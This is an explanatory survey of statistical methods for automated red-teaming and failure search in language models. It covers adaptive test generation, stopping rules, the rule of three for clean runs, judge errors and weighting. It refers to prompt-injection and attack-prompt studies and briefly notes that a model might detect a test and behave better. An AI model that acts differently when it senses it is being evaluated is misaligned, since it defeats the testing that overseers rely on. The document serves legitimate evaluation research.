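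The reported cost of a test question is under ten cents, so a thousand tests would cost less than $100. At that price, reducing the number of queries matters less than finding kinds of failure that the search would otherwise miss.

Other recent reports also describe adaptive testing. In *CART* (2026), each result helps choose the next test. For every target with a baseline, this method found more failures than replaying a fixed set of tests did. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is an attacking model trained through self-play. It had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers on a 2025 set of prompt-injection tests, which hide instructions in material that a model reads.

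### From failing questions to patterns

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what its failures have in common. Huang and colleagues group failing questions by content and kind of error, then have a language model describe each group. This produced 10 to 19 groups for each of four target models, compared with 2 to 6 from failures on existing benchmarks. Similar failures don't prove a pattern, though, since the model may answer most other questions of the same kind correctly.

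*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. The rate was between 0.4 and 0.95 for several methods in which a language model proposes patterns and judges them informally.

To address this, they state each pattern as a hypothesis about a frequency, such as "the model fails more than 20% of questions of this kind", and test it on new queries. The test gives a p-value p, which the program converts into an e-value κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Large e-values are evidence for the pattern. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, the program accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of those e-values is at least K/(αk). With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single accepted pattern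 needs an e-value of at least 200, but five accepted together need only at least 40 each. At κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50.

This lowered the false discovery rate to about the 0.1 target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recover some of the loss with a procedure that doesn't require the tester to fix the number of hypotheses in advance, but it restricts how much of the accumulating evidence the program may use to select the next test.

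### The limits of the candidate generator

When a language model writes the candidates, the surrogate can choose only among those candidates. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse this limit in *Large Discovery Models* for searches that combine a generator with a Gaussian process. They search for good training programs, antibodies and molecules, not for failures, but the mathematics is the same.

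The method is meant to draw each candidate x with probability proportional to p(x)exp(ηa(x)), where p is the generator's probability, a is the acquisition function and η sets how strongly the surrogate influences the choice. In practice, the generator writes a batch of candidates and the program chooses among them by acquisition value.

With upper confidence bounds as the acquisition function, they bound the average regret by a sum of three terms. One is the usual term from information gain, which shrinks with more queries. Another, the discovery gap, covers good candidates beyond the generator's reach, like the representation gap of a decoder. More queries don't reduce it unless they lead the generator to write different things. The remaining term covers good candidates that the generator can write but seldom does:

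ζ + (1/η) log(1/(ρq)).

Here q is the probability that the generator writes a candidate whose acquisition value is within ζ of the best, and ρ is the chance that the bound fails at that step. If q is one in a million, ρ = 0.001 and η = 20, the term is at least 1.04, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. A larger η makes the term smaller, but the formula assumes exact sampling. At the same q, a real batch of 1,000 candidates would have at most a 0.1% chance of containing one within ζ of the best.

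A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token string some positive probability, so formally every prompt is within reach and the discovery gap is zero. But testers care whether a kind of failure is likely to appear within the budget. If one generated question in a thousand would expose a flaw, and the guidance doesn't change that rate, a run of 100 questions misses the flaw 90% of the time. Examples and topics help only if they raise that rate, and examples of known failures may direct the generator away from unknown ones.

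The antibody experiment of Yu and colleagues shows this limit. The language model they used had little knowledge of antibody sequences. When it wrote the sequences itself, adding a surrogate improved only slightly on the language model alone, because the surrogate could select only from the sequences the model had proposed. When the language model instead described a region to search and a separate program filled it with many candidates, the results were close to those of a specialised method.

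The choice of generator also affects failure discovery. *ProEval* reports that StrategyQA questions written from likely failures made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail 40.3% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro generated them and 23.8% when Gemma 3 27B did. The generator must also produce the right answer to its own question, or have a way to check it. If the generator and the target give the same wrong answer, as they did on five of the 80 checked questions, the search records a pass.

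The same study by Yu and colleagues directly compares acquisition functions, using a language model as the generator. In the search for better training programs, expected improvement beat choosing by predicted score alone, and the upper confidence bound did better still. This result comes from a single task in which candidates earn graded scores, and the order could be different in a failure search where nearly every score is zero.

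## What a search that finds no failure shows

A search may end without finding a failure when the budget runs out or when the highest expected improvement falls below a threshold, as in EGO's stopping rule. It may have found none because the model rarely fails, or because the surrogate led the search away from inputs that cause failures. The tester often can't tell which from the scores alone.

### A small expected improvement

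Suppose every tested prompt scored 0, and the surrogate gives every untested prompt a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 0.01. The highest expected improvement is then at most 0.01 × φ(0), or about 0.004. Adding a narrow spike of height 0.9 to f between the tested inputs doesn't change the observed scores, so the surrogate and the expected improvement stay the same too. A rule that stops the search when the highest expected improvement is below 0.005 would stop here, with a regret of 0.9.

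Under the surrogate, such a spike is 90 standard deviations from the mean and practically impossible. The error inequality |f − m| ≤ ‖f‖s implies that a function with this spike has a norm of at least 90. A tester who knew that the norm was at most 5 could conclude that no score exceeds 0.05. But a tester can't determine the norm from the scores, as Bull observed.

*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves a result in the opposite direction, that if the search closes in on the maximum and the surrogate is accurate, expected improvement becomes small everywhere and the stopping rule fires. This doesn't imply that the search has found the maximum whenever the rule fires. The predicted margin m − b equals the true margin f − b minus the prediction error f − m, so the predicted margin can be small when the true margin and the error are both large. At the spike, both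 are 0.9, so the predicted margin is zero.

Even with a correct surrogate, a small expected improvement at each input is weak evidence about the maximum over many inputs. For example, 10,000 untested prompts might have independent scores, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the incumbent is 0.3. Each prompt's expected improvement is then about 0.00004. But the highest of the 10,000 scores averages about 0.385, so the expected regret is about 0.085, over 2,000 times as much. On a finite pool, the expected regret is at most the sum of the expected improvements, so a tester could keep it below 0.01 here by requiring every expected improvement to be below one millionth.

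### Stopping rules that estimate the regret

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, estimates the regret over all inputs together. The program draws many random functions from the surrogate, finds the maximum of each, and counts how often the function's value at the best input found so far is within a chosen tolerance of that maximum. The search stops when the estimated probability of this is high enough, for instance 95%.

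The guarantee holds only if the surrogate is right, and Wilson warns that a bad surrogate can stop the search much too early or much too late. On functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, the stopping rule succeeded in at least 96% of runs. On Hartmann 6, the program had to estimate the kernel's parameters. In a third of those runs, it overestimated the function's smoothness and settled on a local maximum of 3.20 instead of the global maximum of 3.32. The gap of 0.12 was slightly more than the tolerance of 0.1.

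Wilson also tested a rule that stops when the predicted gain from the next query is negligible. To make the rule reliable, Wilson had to set its threshold afterwards, at the tolerance divided by 32,768. A tester facing a new model can't set the threshold afterwards.

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) compares these rules with its own, which stops when a proven upper bound on the regret falls below the tolerance. The table gives results for six-variable functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with a tolerance of 0.1 and at most 512 queries. The ranges cover two noise levels.

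| Stopping rule | Success, true parameters | Mean queries | Success, estimated parameters | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's rule | 92–96% | 14–16 | 18–20% | 8 |
| Negligible predicted gain | 66–70% | 330 | 58–64% | 280–301 |
| Proven regret bound | 100% | 483–510 | 60–72% | 80–124 |

Stopping by the proven bound was reliable when the kernel's parameters were known, but it used nearly the whole budget. With estimated parameters, every rule stopped too early in many runs. Failure search seems especially prone to this problem, because a long series of zeros looks like a very smooth function. Wilson suggests increasing the surrogate's uncertainty with priors that favour shorter length-scales and larger variances.

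### Random queries and the 3/p rule

A tester can get a guarantee without a surrogate by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution, such as a record of what users type. If a random prompt fails with probability p, then n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

so about 3/p queries find a failure with 95% probability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the exact numbers. The set of 520 prompts in the table is the size of AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests.

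| Failure rate p | Queries for a 95% chance of a failure | Chance that 520 queries all pass | Chance that 10,000 all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 90% |

The formula doesn't include prompt length, vocabulary size or a kernel. It also holds for scores that jump from 0 to 1 when one word changes.

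If n prompts all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. The 2026 paper *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential 1983 discussion of the rule and repeats their warning that observing no events doesn't make the risk zero.

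Kaur also asks how much a clean run should change a tester's beliefs about the failure rate. If the tester is deciding between rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. When the higher rate is below about one failure in 72,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds towards half that rate by less than a factor of two.

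### Mixing random queries with the search

A tester can combine this guarantee with expected improvement by making a share ε of the queries random. If a random query finds a failure with probability p, each query then has at least an εp chance of finding one, so about 3/(εp) queries are enough to find a failure with 95% probability. With ε = 0.1 and p = 1 in 10,000, that is 300,000 queries, compared with 30,000 if every query is random.

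If the search finds no failure, only the random queries count towards the bound on p. If 2,000 of the 20,000 queries were random, the tester can conclude that p is below about 0.15%, compared with 0.015% if all of them had been random. The tester accepts the looser bound in exchange for a better chance of finding a failure.

Bull's random queries are uniform over the domain, but uniform random token strings are nearly all gibberish, so finding no failures among them gives little evidence about ordinary use. The random prompts also need to be redrawn after each repair, since a developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

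### The distribution behind the guarantee

The 3/p rule covers average behaviour under the stated distribution, but the worst prompt may score 1 however small p is. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that answers a million prompts a day fails about 100 times a day, and an attacker who knows a failing prompt can use it repeatedly.

Finding no failures under one distribution of prompts may be no evidence about the failure rate under another. In Kaur's extreme case, all failures lie in a region that test prompts almost never reach but users' prompts almost always do. To apply a bound from testing to use, the tester needs an assumption connecting the two distributions. For example, if no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. With c = 50, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 200.

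Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.19 with one another but only about 0.06 with the user queries. The user sample represents ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Prompts written from templates also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If each template yields m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives a rough effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 prompts count as about 8,800, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.034%.

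### An adaptive search as one trial

The 3/n formula assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, so n can't be the number of expected-improvement queries. Each of those queries depends on earlier scores. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many queries it contains.

A single search that finds no failure can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose the search would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the search would instead find failures in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and a tester would have to measure the actual ones.

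The tester can estimate the first rate by running the same search several times on a model with a known flaw. If the search usually misses that flaw, finding nothing in a new model gives little reassurance. The estimate may still be too optimistic if the new model detects the test and behaves better.

### Prompts that fail only sometimes

A prompt that fails with probability q passes all r independent trials with probability (1 − q)^r. At q = 0.1, one trial misses the failure 90% of the time and ten trials miss it 35% of the time. The tester needs 29 trials to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

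Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability that one fixed prompt produces a harmful reply. In one experiment, a limit of 1,000 tokens allowed about a dozen replies. None were harmful, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability was zero to about 26%. In most cases like this, they could prove that the probability was above zero by finding harmful replies and adding up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. Some of these lower bounds were below 10⁻²⁰. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a black-box tester lacks.

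Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attack prompts and ran each one 50 times to measure its probability of success. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked often. Running each prompt only once would have misclassified some attacks in both groups, because weak attacks occasionally succeed and strong ones occasionally fail.

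The researchers then showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and asked it to improve the attack generator's instructions. This helped more than using pairs whose outcomes differed on a single run. Fifty repetitions can't show that a prompt is safe, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50. GPT-4o generated the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so all three roles may share the same blind spots.

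A given number of runs is more likely to find a first failure if each run uses a new prompt. Suppose 1% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. Running a hundred different prompts once each has a 39% chance of producing a failure, while running ten prompts ten times each has less than a 10% chance. Repetition becomes worthwhile once a prompt seems likely to fail and the tester wants to estimate its f(x).

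Reports need to make clear whether they count prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot, which lists harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that fail, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which matters more to users.

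### Errors of the automatic judge

All these bounds apply only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects a share d of real failures, a clean run of n random queries bounds the real failure rate by 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. In the human check of Bayesian red teaming, the classifier detected 131 of the 186 exchanges that people found offensive, or 70%. If that share applied to random prompts, 30,000 clean queries would give a bound of about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the judge always misses some kind of failure, more queries will not reveal it.

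False alarms distort a search more than they distort a random sample. If one random prompt in 1,000 causes a real failure and the judge wrongly flags another one in 1,000, about half the failures reported in a random sample are real. But a search uses the judge's scores to choose its next prompts. If the wrongly flagged prompts share a topic or style, expected improvement can steer the search toward them, and it may then use most of its evaluations there and miss the real failures.

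*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports a similar problem with faulty labels. The tests were film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. A surrogate selected the sentences on which it predicted Llama 2 70B would do worst. Of the 45 sentences with the largest losses (the study's measure of prediction error), 75% were mislabelled. With 400 labels, the squared error of the estimated average loss was over three times that of random testing. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem.

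People can check every failure that a search reports, but the passes are harder to check because there are so many. If they review 300 random passes and find no missed failures, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1% of passes are missed failures, which is far too coarse to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### The failure rate among chosen tests

When a search does find failures, the share of chosen tests that fail is usually higher than the model's failure rate. For expected improvement on the Bloom pool, that share is about 13 times the failure rate.

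A tester can correct this by weighting the results if the prompts were selected at random with known probabilities. Suppose a pool has N prompts and each test selects prompt i with probability q(i), with repeats allowed. Weighting each score by 1/(Nq(i)) makes the average an unbiased estimate of the pool's mean score, because the weight cancels the selection probability.

For example, 20 of 100 suspicious prompts fail, as do 9 of 900 ordinary ones, so the true rate is 2.9%. A tester who spends half the tests on each group sees a failure rate of about 10.5%. The weights are 0.2 for suspicious prompts and 1.8 for ordinary ones, and the weighted average is

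0.5 × 20% × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1% × 1.8 = 2.9%.

If the tester never repeats a prompt, the probabilities change as the pool shrinks. The active-testing study uses a formula for this case by Farquhar and others, in which the m-th of M tests has the weight

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which that test selected its prompt. Under uniform random selection, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

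Weighting can remove the bias from an estimate of the average loss only if every remaining prompt has some chance of selection. Ordinary expected improvement always takes the highest-rated prompt, so the others have no chance. Choosing a tenth of the queries at random fixes this in principle, but in a large pool the prompts that expected improvement chose then get almost no weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the random ones. Active testing instead draws each prompt with probability proportional to its predicted loss. If the predictions were perfect and repeats allowed, every weighted result would equal the true average.

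The study's surrogates were language models given a few labelled examples in their prompts and no further training. The 32% reduction in median error reported earlier is for this method. The study also tried averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool, as *ProEval* does with its Gaussian process. With these surrogates, averaging was usually less accurate than weighting.

Weak surrogates gave no advantage. Gemma 3 1B answered only 25% of the four-choice questions in MMLU correctly, which is no better than guessing, and choosing tests with it didn't beat random testing. Llama 2 7B was used to select test sentences for Llama 2 70B, which had to judge whether each was subjective. The smaller model's predicted losses had a correlation of −0.03 with the larger model's actual losses, and the resulting estimate was about as accurate as one from random testing.

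Some of these failures produced larger errors than random testing, although the study describes them as graceful. When Llama 2 7B chose MMLU questions for Llama 2 70B with examples in its prompt, the squared error after 400 labels was 30% higher than with random testing. With the 70B model itself as the surrogate, it was 40% higher.

The models in these experiments made mistakes on at least 4% of items, so the results are weak evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. The study estimates error by repeatedly resampling the weighted results of one run. If every score in the run is 0, the estimated error is also 0, however few tests were run. The tester then needs a bound like the rule of three. If each test selects every prompt with at least a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform selection, and repeats are allowed, n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that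 the failure rate in the pool is below about 30/n.
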